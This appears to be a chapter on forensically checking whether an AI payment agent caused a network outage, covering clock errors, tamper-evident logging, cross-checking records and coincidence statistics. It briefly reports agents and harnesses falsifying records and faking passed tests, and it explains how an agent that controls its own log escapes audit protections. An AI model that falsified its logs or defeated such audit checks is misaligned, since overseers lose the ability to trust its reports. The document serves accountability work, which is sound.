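Real clock errors may not follow the assumptions in this calculation. A time-zone mistake puts a log off by an hour, which is far outside a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If both machines took their time from the same server, an error in that server would shift both times equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. An investigator who knows that the agent responds to alerts also has a reason to think the failure came first, so the probability that it did should be higher than 19%.

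These errors limit how narrow the coincidence window can be, because the records are not precise enough to support a window narrower than the combined clock error. In this example, the error in the gap will be within 4.4 seconds about 95% of the time. A command that took one to three seconds to stop the network could therefore appear in the logs anywhere from 7.4 seconds before the stop to 3.4 seconds after it. The investigator has to search nearly 11 seconds of the log instead of two. On average, that search will find more than five times as many unrelated commands, including some that the agent seems to have issued after the network had stopped.

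## Checking whether the logs are complete and unaltered

The investigator now has nearly 11 seconds of log to search. Better clocks would shorten that stretch, but they would not help if somebody had changed its entries or if some of the agent's commands had never reached the log.

### Five faults in a log

Someone may have changed a log entry after a program wrote it. If the payment agent sent its command at 14:02 and someone changed the recorded time to 14:07:30, the log would show a false match. Changing a correct time of 14:07:30 to 14:02 would hide a real match.

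Someone may have deleted an entry. Deletion usually hides a match, because the harmful command disappears from the log, but it can also create a false match. If an engineer's mistyped command stopped the network and the engineer deleted the record of it, the agent's harmless command would be the only one left from around the time the network stopped.

Some log entries are false when they are written. Faulty software might log a settings change that the network rejected, or record a change as a check. People can also plant entries. A contractor whose mistake stopped the network has a motive to blame the agent, and so does an intruder who wants to mislead investigators. If an intruder uses the agent's account, the network will record the intruder's commands under the agent's name. Agents can falsify records too, as METR found in transcripts from the July attack on Hugging Face. The chance that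 an entry is false limits how much even a very close match can raise the odds that the agent caused the disaster.

An action may never reach the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such gaps in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness (the software that runs an agent, carries out its commands and usually writes its log). When a model asked for several commands at once, SWE-agent rejected the request and saved no record of the request or the rejection. It dropped requests, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the saved records showed the gaps. The rejected commands never ran, so these gaps hid no harm, but a similar gap could hide a command that did run. It could also create a false match if a second agent stopped the network by an unlogged route and the first agent's command was the only one on record.

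Even if every entry is genuine, someone with an interest in the result may have chosen which logs to hand over. An operator could leave out the logs of the agent that caused the failure. A company that wanted to blame the agent could supply only the logs from the ten minutes before the failure. The investigator would then see one configuration command followed by a failure, but not the 300 similar commands the agent had sent that day without causing harm.

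### Securing the records

The investigator first finds out which people and programs could add, change or delete entries in each log at the time of the failure. The list should include the agent, its harness, administrators, suppliers' support staff, and any automatic job that deletes old entries. If the payment agent's operator access extends to the control server's log files, the agent could have written to both logs, so the server's log is weaker confirmation of the agent's log.

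The investigator should next copy the logs before they disappear. Repairs overwrite files, and a virtual machine's log may vanish when the operator shuts the machine down. The investigator should ask for the logs of every agent that had access, covering several ordinary weeks as well as the day of the failure. This makes it harder for anyone to supply only the logs that suit them, and it shows how often each agent normally sends commands. If the operator will provide only extracts, the investigator should find out who chose them and how. The investigator can also compare the logs with the model provider's bills. If the provider charged for 1,000 requests and the logs contain 940, 60 are missing.

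The investigator also calculates a *hash* of each copy and gives the hash to someone outside the organisation. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. If someone later alleges that the investigator altered a copy, anyone can recalculate its hash and compare it with the one held outside the organisation.

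The simplest way to find gaps is to look for replies without requests, unusual silences and, in logs with numbered entries, missing numbers. Suppose the payment agent's log averages one entry every five seconds, or 12 a minute. If entries came at random, the probability that a given minute had none would be e^(−12), or about 6 in a million. But agents tend to work in bursts, which makes silences more likely, so the investigator should check how often the same agent has gone quiet before treating a silent minute as suspicious.

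A software bug can leave a gap in a log, so a gap alone does not show that anyone tampered with it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a software bug at HM Courts & Tribunals Service, which runs the courts in England and Wales. The bug lost or overwrote evidence or made it appear lost.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A *tamper-evident log* is a log built so that an investigator can detect later changes to its entries. Most designs start from a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the payment agent's log, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer):

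| Entry | Time | Event | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:07:26 | Agent reads the transaction rate | none |
| 2 | 14:07:30 | Agent sends a configuration command | 3f9a |
| 3 | 14:07:33 | Agent receives an error | c71e |

Suppose someone changes the time in entry 2 to 14:07:40, to make it look as if the command came after the stop. An investigator checks the chain as follows:

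1. The investigator calculates the hash of entry 1 and gets 3f9a. This matches the value stored in entry 2, so entry 1 is unchanged.
2. The investigator calculates the hash of entry 2. Because the time has changed, the result is now 08d4.
3. Entry 3 still contains c71e, so entry 2 is not the entry that the program originally wrote.

Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain, because entry 3 would follow an entry whose hash is 3f9a, not c71e.

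A hash chain alone cannot show whether someone has changed or removed the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. Someone who controls the whole log could also change any entry and then recalculate all the hashes. To detect either kind of tampering, an investigator needs a copy of the latest hash from a place that person could not reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, lets operators export the latest hash for this reason. It also numbers its entries, so its checking program can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

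### Keys, trees and timestamps

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs from intruders by using a different secret key for each entry. The logging machine starts with a key that a trusted second machine also holds. It uses the key to calculate a code for the first entry, puts the key through a one-way function to produce the next key, and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at 14:10 finds only the current key and cannot work backwards to the earlier ones. If the intruder rewrites the entry for 14:07:30, the trusted machine can detect that its code is wrong.

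This method, known as forward security, protects only what the machine wrote before the intruder arrived. In a message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only if "the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". A payment agent that controls the machine writing its log is like an intruder who arrived before the first entry, so forward security protects none of that log.

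Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume instead that the machine keeping the log may be untrustworthy from the beginning, so it must keep proving to outside auditors that it has not altered the log. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree to keep these proofs short. With four entries, A to D, the machine hashes each entry, combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another, and then combines those two into a root hash, which it signs and publishes. To prove that C is in the log, the machine needs to supply only C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor can calculate the root hash from these and compare it with the published one.

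For a log of 80 million entries, such a proof took 3 kilobytes, where a simple hash chain might need 800 megabytes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. But auditors have to request these proofs regularly, and at least one auditor has to be honest. Crosby and Wallach also accept that a malicious program can put garbage into the log, which the tree will then preserve.

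An outside timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time. The operator sends the latest hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' sessions, uses such timestamps. If the authority stamped the payment agent's latest hash at 14:08, every entry up to that point in the chain existed by 14:08. An entry that someone planted at 15:00 to blame the agent would not be in the stamped chain. The timestamp does not show how long before 14:08 a program wrote an entry, or whether the entry was true.

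The authority should also be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log (one that accepts new entries but no changes) still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents built from several of these parts and reports tests of what each one added. The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 actions at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed 90% of the edits and deletions, missing only those at the final entry. Adding a tree for each batch of 100 actions raised this to 100%. Neither could reveal a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Publishing a hash for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers,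 revealed every fork.

The recorder took about 48 millionths of a second per action, and the team estimated that publishing the hashes would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost blockchain. Neither the time nor the expense is a good reason to leave these protections out. The delay before publication is a more serious problem. At one action a second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill, and until then nobody outside has its hash. The last entries before a failure matter most to an investigator, and they are the most likely to be in an unpublished batch. Smaller batches shorten the delay, but batches of ten would raise the estimated cost to about $23 per 100,000 actions.

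Bindschaedler and colleagues got their detection figures from artificial logs and attacks they chose themselves. They also do not aim to ensure that logs are complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, their system has no record of it to protect.

### Comparing the log with a second record

None of these methods can detect an entry that was false when a program wrote it. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to aider, a program that runs a coding agent, and making aider write false records as it worked. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

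The team also kept a second log outside the harness. One part copied every message between the harness and the model, and the other recorded the programs that ran and the files that changed. A script then compared the two logs. The harness had omitted any record that appeared only in the outside log, and had fabricated or rewritten any that appeared only in its own. The script identified all 28 false records.

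In an earlier test, the script found 109 of 115 altered records, but under the exceptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered ones. False alarms fell to one only with further exceptions, some of which the team wrote after seeing the records. In a later, stricter test, the team fixed the comparison rules before making the runs. The script then found 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

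Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. Panels of three people identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. One AI model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the clean ones.

In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The copied messages contained the same false result. The outside log revealed the change in all 11 runs where this happened, because it had separately recorded that the test program ended with an error. A second log should therefore record what happened on the machine as well as the messages between the agent and its harness.

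These experiments used tasks of at most seven minutes, and a dishonest operator could have rewritten the outside log. The team could check the operator against the model provider's own copies, and all 708 copies it retrieved matched. Few investigators will have such a log. Dai and colleagues used AI models to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

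An investigator will usually have to look for an *independent record*, a record of the same events that the agent and its operator could not alter. For the payment network, the cloud provider may have recorded traffic leaving the agent's machine, although those records may show that data was sent without showing the command. The model provider may have kept the agent's requests, but it has an interest in clearing its own model. The banks that use the network will have their own records of when transactions began to fail, which can confirm when the network stopped but not who sent the command.

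The investigator also checks the agent's log against outside records, and those records against the log. If the agent's log has a command at 14:07:30 but the cloud provider's complete traffic records show no data leaving the agent's machine around then, someone may have planted the entry. If the control server received a command that isn't in the agent's log, the log may be incomplete, or someone else may have sent the command. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example: an agent's signed and hash-chained log lists three emails, but the company's mail server shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao treats the sender as unknown until another record identifies it.

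Clearing an agent takes more evidence than catching an omission. One reliable outside record can show that the agent did something its log leaves out, but showing that it did nothing else requires outside records that would have captured any other action it could have taken. Zhao proves that if omitting an action from the log would produce exactly the same records as never taking it, no analysis of those records can distinguish the two cases. The proof assumes that the party keeping the log may omit actions but never invents them, so it does not cover planted entries.

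Regulation may not ensure that the missing record is kept. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao notes, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

### The Horizon convictions

If there is no independent record to check a log against, a court still has to decide whether to trust it. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

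Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to make a computer record inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and the present presumption replaced it in 2000. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted this change.

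The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who run its local branches, over shortfalls that appeared in its Horizon accounting software, which turned out to be faulty. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares this with a reported 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years. The rise from about eight convictions a year to more than 50 should have prompted someone to check the new software before concluding that subpostmasters had become much less honest.

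Many of Horizon's figures were false when the software produced them, so a hash chain would have preserved the errors. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had also been able to insert, edit or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, as the High Court found in 2019. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. An entry in a branch's accounts therefore did not prove that anyone at the branch had made it, just as an entry under an agent's name does not prove that the agent took the logged action.

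In principle, a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption by showing that Horizon might have been faulty, and the prosecution would then have had to prove that it was working. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the information needed to show a possible fault. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that when subpostmasters later sued, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them proving that Horizon was to blame. Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 that quashed the convictions.

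DIGIT reports that the government attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, not to the presumption alone, and that a different presumption would not have prevented those failures. That is a fair objection, but the Post Office would have had much less to gain from withholding the evidence if it had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable.

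The presumption still applies after the scandal. Between January and April 2025, the government asked for evidence on reforming it, and in September 2026 the government was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a speaker in the House of Lords in March 2026 calling it absurd that the law still treated computer evidence as reliable. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that Lord Stockwood, a minister, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

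The UK government suggested that new rules should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. An agent's log could count as either, since software generates it to record what the agent did, so the new rules might not cover it.

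## Measuring how strong a close match is

Even a complete and genuine log mostly records actions that did no harm. A command issued two seconds before a failure is strong evidence only if the agent's ordinary activity would rarely produce a command that close to the failure by chance, so the investigator has to calculate how often it would.

### The chance of an accidental match

The formula is the same as for release dates, but with the rate of relevant actions, r, and the length of the coincidence window, w. To derive it, divide the window into n slices, each too short to contain more than one action. If unrelated actions fall at random, each slice contains one with probability rw/n, so the chance that all the slices are empty is (1 − rw/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rw), which gives:

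**P(accidental match) = 1 − e^(−rw)**

Suppose the investigator has now aligned the payment network's logs to within 1.5 seconds either way. A harmful command takes one to three seconds to stop the network, so it could appear in the logs anywhere from 4.5 seconds before the recorded stop to half a second after it, a window of 5 seconds. Suppose also that if the agent was the cause, there is a 90% chance of finding a matching command. The other 10% covers slower effects and lost entries.

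If the agent sends 40 configuration commands a day, r is 40/86,400 per second and the chance of an accidental match, rw, is about 0.0023. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.0023, or about 390. Prior odds of 1 to 50 then give a probability of about 89% that the agent stopped the network. The ratio would have been about 180 with the window of nearly 11 seconds that the unaligned clocks required.

Now suppose the investigator counts every logged action, including each time the agent reads a setting or checks the transaction rate. On a busy afternoon the log might have an entry every 4 seconds. Then rw is 5/4, the chance of an accidental match is about 71%, and the ratio is about 1.3. That is barely higher than the ratio of about 1.2 for the model's release date, even though the gap is two seconds instead of 17 days.

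The investigator should count only actions of a kind that could have stopped the network, which normally excludes reading the transaction rate. An investigator can also count too few actions. After seeing that the command changed a time limit, they might count only changes to time limits, find two a day, and report a ratio of about 7,800. But if any configuration command in the window would have looked just as suspicious, the right ratio is still 390.

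The rate also has to be the one for the time of day when the failure happened. If the agent sends all 40 commands during an eight-hour working day, its rate during those hours is three times the daily average, so the ratio for a stop at 14:07 falls to about 130.

The investigator may not know the rate well. Brümmer's *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2011) uses simplified DNA profiles to show that the size of a likelihood ratio should depend on how much data supports the estimated frequencies. Suppose the investigator checks 100 five-second windows from ordinary days and finds no configuration commands. Treating the chance as zero would make the ratio infinite. Laplace's rule of succession, one of the estimates Brümmer discusses, adds one to the number of hits and two to the number of trials, which gives a chance of 1/102 and a ratio of about 92. If the investigator checks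 10,000 windows and finds commands in 23, the same rule gives a ratio of about 375.

### Why a finer clock stops helping

The formula for accidental matches assumes that the records are sound. Let q be the probability that falsification or a serious clock error would produce a match even though the agent did not cause the stop. A planted entry would be one example, and a clock that someone had reset would be another. The small clock errors that the window already allows for do not count. If no such fault produced a match, which has probability 1 − q, an unrelated command still could have. The denominator of the likelihood ratio becomes:

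**P(match given not the cause) = q + (1 − q)(1 − e^(−rw))**

If q is 1%, the denominator rises from 0.23% to about 1.23%, and the ratio falls from 390 to about 73. At prior odds of 1 to 50, the probability that the agent was the cause falls from 89% to about 59%.

A narrower window makes an accidental match less likely, but it doesn't change q, because someone who plants an entry will give it a convincing time that fits a narrow window as easily as a wide one. The denominator therefore cannot fall below q, however small w becomes, and the ratio cannot exceed 0.9/q, which is 90 if q is 1%.

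| Window | Ratio if q = 0 | Ratio if q = 0.1% | Ratio if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 390 | 270 | 73 |
| 1 second | 1,900 | 620 | 86 |
| 0.1 seconds | 19,000 | 860 | 90 |

These figures assume 40 commands a day and a network so predictable that even the shortest window has a 90% chance of containing a harmful command. If q is 1%, a clock that allowed a window 50 times narrower would raise the ratio only from 73 to 90. An independent record that reduced q to 0.1% would raise the ratio from 73 to 270 without better clocks.

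There is no formula for q. The investigator has to judge it from who could write to both logs, whether an outside timestamp covers the entry, and whether an independent record agrees, and so should report the ratio for several values of q. The choice of q can change how an expert would describe the evidence in court. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry, 2020) gives a verbal scale, taken from earlier forensic work, on which a ratio of 390 is "moderately strong" support and a ratio of 73 is only "moderate".

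### When the agent was responding to the fault

An agent that watches for trouble can send a command just before a complete stop because the trouble has already begun. Suppose half of the payment network's stops begin with a slowdown, and the agent responds to 80% of those slowdowns by sending a command inside the window. There is then about a 40% chance of a match even if the agent never causes a stop, so the ratio falls from 390 to about 2.2. Timestamps accurate to a millionth of a second would not help, because the command did come before the stop.

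To test for this, the investigator checks what the agent knew when it sent the command. The log shows that the agent read the transaction rate at 14:07:26, four seconds before the command. If the rate was already falling, the trouble started before the command. If the rate was normal, the agent was probably not responding to a slowdown, unless it received some other warning in the next four seconds.

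The investigator can also test the match against the agent's history by finding earlier slowdowns that ended without a stop and counting how often the agent sent a command within seconds after one. If it did so after most of them, it habitually responds to slowdowns, so when a slowdown turns into a stop, one of its commands will tend to come just before the stop.

### When one trigger set off both

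A close match can also arise when neither event caused the other. Suppose a bank sends an unusually large batch of payments at 14:07:28. The agent has instructions to change a setting whenever such a batch arrives, so it sends its command at 14:07:30. The batch overloads the network, which stops at 14:07:32. There was no slowdown before the command, the clocks are right and the log is genuine, but the network would have stopped even if the agent had done nothing.

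Investigators can test this by comparing earlier batches of the same size that arrived with the agent on and with it off. Suppose there were 30 of each. If the network stopped after six batches with the agent on and five with it off, the batches are probably enough to stop the network by themselves. If it stopped six times with the agent on and never with it off, the agent probably contributed. If the agent made no difference, the chance that all six stops would fall in its 30 batches is about 1.2%.

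This comparison works only if the two groups of batches are otherwise alike. If an operator switched the agent off at night, when the network has spare capacity, the agent would appear to cause harm even if it didn't. Ryalen, Stensrud and Røysland (2026), in *On causal inference with marked point process data*, give sufficient conditions for estimating causal effects from records of timed events, including exchangeability and positivity. Exchangeability requires, roughly, that the cases with and without the action would have turned out alike if the action had been taken in both groups or in neither. Positivity requires that the action be possible but not certain in each relevant situation.

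If the agent has responded to every large batch, the positivity condition fails, and a longer log of the same behaviour will not separate the agent's effect from the batch's. The operator would have to create the missing cases by switching the agent off for some randomly chosen batches, preferably on a test copy of the network.

### When the network fails more than once

Repeated failures let the investigator check whether matches are more common than chance would produce. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2016), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, describe a general method. For N actions scattered at random over a period T, the chance that at least one falls in the window before a given failure is:

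**p = 1 − (1 − w/(T − τ))^N**

The lag τ (tau) moves the window further back from the failure. If the payment network took ten minutes to apply a command, the investigator would set τ to 600 seconds and search the log around ten minutes before each stop. With no lag and 40 commands a day, p is again about 0.23%.

If the failures are far enough apart that their windows don't overlap, the number of accidental matches follows a binomial distribution. For F failures, the chance of exactly K matches is:

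**P(K matches) = [F! / (K!(F − K)!)] × p^K × (1 − p)^(F − K)**

Suppose the payment network stops six times in a month. The chance that two or more of the stops match a configuration command by accident is about 1 in 12,500. If every logged action counts, p is 71%, and the chance of four or more accidental matches is about 77%. Donges and colleagues advise using computer simulations instead of the formula when there are few events or the windows are wide, so an investigator with six stops should check these figures by simulation.

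Event coincidence analysis uses two rates. The precursor rate is the share of failures that follow an action, and the trigger rate is the share of actions that precede a failure. If two of the six stops follow a command, the precursor rate is 33%. If the agent sent 1,200 commands that month and two of them preceded stops, the trigger rate is about 0.17%. The agent may still have caused those stops, because a few of its commands may be harmful even if most are not. The low trigger rate is a reason for the investigator to look for something unusual about those two commands.

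Swapping the two series in the formula gives a systematic check of whether the agent responds to failures. The swapped formula tests whether commands follow failures more often than they would by chance.

Repeated matches add less evidence when the same mistake could explain all of them. When q is 1%, one match has a ratio of 73. If errors in two matches were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 5,400. But if one person could have planted both entries, or one faulty clock could have created both matches, the combined ratio is only about 81. If the claim is that the agent's commands caused all the stops, each stop without a matching command divides the odds by about ten.

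### What floods and epidemics show about timing

Donges and colleagues tested their method on 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemics recorded around the world from 1950 to 2009. They compared the real number of matches within each country with the number in 1,000 sets of simulated dates. About 20% of epidemics came within a month after a flood, and about 7% of floods were followed by an epidemic within a month. Both shares were higher than chance would explain.

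With a 12-month window, more than half of the epidemics followed a flood. This is not necessarily stronger evidence than 20%, because a wider window also includes more unrelated floods. For windows longer than three months, matches exceeded chance only once the window reached about nine months.

The association returns at nine to 13 months, which may reflect a common trigger. In tropical countries, floods and many epidemics both tend to come in the rainy season, so a flood in one rainy season can match an unrelated epidemic in the next. The simulations did not reproduce the seasons because they scattered events evenly across the whole period. Donges and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the long windows. An investigator who treated an agent's commands as equally likely at every hour would make the same mistake if both the commands and the failures were more common in the afternoon.

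Clustering can make a match look stronger than it is, even without a shared season. In *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?*, Scharwächter and Müller (2020) compared the dates of 17 terrorist attacks with the daily number of Twitter posts using particular keywords. Busy days on Twitter tend to cluster, so they derived a version of the test that allows for this. They still found that the attacks systematically preceded bursts of posts with an anti-Muslim hashtag. For the payment network, six stops within one minute, during a burst of commands, are little stronger evidence than a single match.

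### Shifting one record in time

An investigator can allow for bursts in the agent's log without a formula by shifting one record in time. For example, the investigator could add 200 seconds to every time in the log, leave the failure times unchanged, and look for matches again. Any match would then be accidental, because the two events did not happen together. After thousands of different shifts, the share that produce a match estimates the chance of an accidental match. This estimate allows for bursts because each shift moves the whole log and keeps every burst intact.

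If 23 of 10,000 shifts put a configuration command in the window, the chance is 0.23%, which matches the formula. If 300 do, the chance is 3% and the ratio is 30, and the investigator should use the result from the shifts instead of the formula's.

Astronomers use this test to check whether gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, come from the same events as flashes of gamma rays. *Search for Coincident Gravitational Wave and Long Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2022) counts a flash as a match if it came up to 10 seconds after the wave. The researchers shifted the gamma-ray data in steps of 200 seconds, much longer than the 10-second window, so that a real pair could not be counted as an accidental one.

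For an agent, shifts of whole days are also useful because they preserve the time of day. If a command still falls just before 14:07:32 after most of these shifts, the agent usually sends one at that time, and the match on the day of the failure is unremarkable. But a month of logs allows only about 30 whole-day shifts. Even if none of them produced a match, the estimated chance of a match would be 1/32 by Laplace's rule, and the ratio could be no higher than about 29.

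Shifting the log breaks every connection between the two records, including those that exist because the agent responds to trouble or because one trigger sets off both the agent's activity and the trouble. If the matches disappear after a shift, the investigator has evidence of a connection but still has to find out what kind it is.

### Comparing two whole records

Forensic statisticians have studied the related problem of whether the same person produced two streams of computer events. In *Analyzing user-event data using score-based likelihood ratios with marked point processes*, Galbraith and Smyth used seven days of computer logs from 28 people. They scored how closely two streams mingled in time, and found that the scores had "significant discriminative power" between pairs from one person and pairs from different people.

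Galbraith, Smyth and Stern (2020) developed two ways to judge such scores in *Quantifying the association between discrete event time series*. If the investigator has logs from many other people, they can calculate a score-based likelihood ratio, which is how common the observed score is among pairs from the same source divided by how common it is among pairs from different sources. If there is only one pair of streams, the investigator can repeatedly resample the times in one of them. The coincidental match probability is the proportion of resampled streams that match the other stream at least as closely as the real one did. It serves much the same purpose as a time shift.

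The team tested these methods on simulated data and two real sets of computer logs, and described all the results as accurate. An investigator with only one failure has much less to compare, because the series contains a single event.

Galbraith's (2020) slides on his doctoral research, *Statistical Methods for the Forensic Analysis of User-Event Data*, give error rates for a similar test that used places instead of times. The test compared two months of Twitter locations from Orange County, California, to judge whether they came from one account. A likelihood ratio calculated directly from the locations identified 38% of the same-account pairs and wrongly matched 3.8% of the different-account pairs. For one score-based ratio the figures were 61% and 16%, and for a coincidental match probability they were 45% and 21%. Dividing the first figure in each pair by the second gives the weight of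 a declared match, which is about 10, 4 and 2 respectively. These rates do not apply to agents' logs, but they are a reason to ask for measured error rates before accepting that a method is accurate.

A score also discards information. Garton and colleagues simulated a simple case in which they could calculate both the true likelihood ratio and a score-based one. The two could differ greatly and even support opposite conclusions. In one setting, when the evidence came from a different source, the score-based ratio was more than 20,000 times the true one in about 20% of simulated cases. They argue that most large differences would not affect a juror who considered only which band of the verbal scale the ratio fell in. The two ratios fell in the same band in 69% to 99% of cases, depending on the setting. They conclude that score-based ratios can still be practical under reasonable assumptions.

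An investigator could use these methods to check who was using the agent's account. If the agent's requests in the model provider's records mingle closely in time with the commands the payment network received, the agent probably sent those commands. The methods would not show whether any of the commands stopped the network.

### The neutron stars of August 2017

On 17 August 2017, the LIGO and Virgo detectors recorded gravitational waves from the merger of two neutron stars (the very dense remains of dead stars) at 12:41:04 UTC. Less than two seconds later, at 12:41:06, the Fermi satellite detected a short burst of gamma rays. The closeness in time gave astronomers good reason to conclude that the two signals, named GW170817 and GRB 170817A, came from the same event.

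The teams behind the detectors worked out the chance of a coincidence in *Gravitational Waves and Gamma-Rays from a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017). They measured the delay as 1.74 seconds, give or take 0.05. Fermi had detected 351 short bursts in 3,324 days, during which it was switched on 85% of the time. Allowing for a burst up to 1.74 seconds before or after the merger, the chance that an unrelated one would come so close was:

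**2 × 1.74 seconds × 351 / (3,324 days × 0.85) = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000**

This calculation uses the observed delay as its window, which can exaggerate how surprising a match is. Here it made little difference. Theorists had already predicted that gamma rays would begin within a few seconds of a merger, and an earlier search had used a window from one second before to five seconds after. At Fermi's usual detection rate, the chance of an unrelated burst falling in that six-second window is about 1 in 116,000.

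The records were also unusually safe from tampering and mistakes. *Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017) reports that Fermi's system sent out a notice of the burst 14 seconds after detecting it, and that LIGO's software registered the merger about six minutes after the burst. No one knew about the merger when the notice went out, so no one could have adjusted the time of the burst to fit it. A second satellite, INTEGRAL, also recorded the burst.

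Even so, according to *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026), the match in time was a 4.4 sigma result, short of the five sigma customary in physics, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. The signals' positions in the sky also matched. LIGO and Virgo placed the merger within a region of 28 square degrees, which lay entirely inside the 1,100 square degrees where Fermi placed the burst. The detector teams randomly moved and rotated the maps of 164 earlier bursts and found that unrelated positions would agree this well about 1% of the time. Multiplying that by the chance of the timing match gave 1 in 20 million, or 5.3 sigma.

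Ashton, Burns and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Bayes' rule in *Coincident detection significance in multimessenger astronomy* (2017). They found that the agreement in position multiplied the odds of a common source by about 32, and the final odds were more than a million to one. Most of the increase came from the timing, because short gamma-ray bursts are rare. Fermi detects about one every eight days, while the payment agent sends about 320 configuration commands in the same period.

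The same kind of match is much weaker evidence when candidates are common. *Potential Gravitational-wave and Gamma-ray Multi-messenger Candidate from Oct. 30, 2015* (2019) describes a search that included many weak signals and allowed delays of up to 3.4 seconds. The researchers expected one accidental match in 48 days of data. In *A Joint Fermi-GBM and LIGO/Virgo Analysis of Compact Binary Mergers* (2020), another team rejected a candidate pair partly because chance would produce a match that good about once every ten and a half days. The gamma-ray signal's character and position also counted against the pair.

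For an agent, the closest equivalent to sky position is the part of the system that failed. Suppose the payment network has 30 groups of servers, each equally likely to fail first, and the group that the agent's command changed is the first to stop. If the command was unrelated to the failure, the chance of this match is 1 in 30. The match also helps rule out a clock error, which would not make the right servers fail, but it doesn't rule out forgery, because a forger could name the right servers in the false entry.

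The merger produced both the gravitational waves and the gamma rays. The waves reached Earth first, but they did not cause the gamma rays. The timing and sky positions connected the two signals, but the astronomers needed the physics of neutron stars to explain how one event could produce both.

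## Tracing the steps from action to failure

Astronomers used physics to connect the two signals from the neutron stars. To connect the payment agent's command to the network stopping two seconds later, the investigator needs *intermediate events*, the recorded steps between an agent's action and a failure. These steps often show whether the agent caused the trouble, reacted to it, or was responding to the same thing that caused it.

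### Five steps in two seconds

Before the command, the network's servers gave a customer's bank 2 seconds to approve a payment and rejected the payment if no answer came. The command cut that limit to 0.2 seconds for group 12, one of the network's 30 groups of servers. Many banks take longer than 0.2 seconds to answer, so group 12 would have started rejecting good payments.

For each step, the investigator asks which record shows it, what links it to the previous step, whether the time between the two is physically plausible, and what else could have caused it.

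| Step | Record | Tie to the step before | Time since the step before | What else could have produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the command | Agent's log, 14:07:30.0 | – | – | Someone else using the agent's account |
| Control server receives it | Entry 4,812, 14:07:30.2 | Request number 7c41e09b | 0.2 s | Someone resending a copied command |
| Group 12's time limit changes | Entry 4,813, 14:07:30.6 | Same request number, stored with configuration version 318 | 0.4 s | An engineer's change at the same moment |
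| Group 12 rejects payments | Entry 4,814, 14:07:31.1 | Error messages that name version 318 | 0.5 s | Slow answers from the banks |
| Network stops | Entry 4,815, 14:07:32.0 | None | 0.9 s | A fault somewhere else in the network |

The first interval, 0.2 seconds, is measured between two machines' clocks that the investigator has aligned only to within 1.5 seconds, so it is well within the margin of error. The other three intervals all come from the control server's clock, so they would be right even if that clock was off by an hour.

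The half-second between the change and the first rejection is plausible. If the new limit applies only to payments that arrive after the change, no payment can reach it in less than 0.2 seconds, so a rejection 0.1 seconds after the change would have needed another cause.

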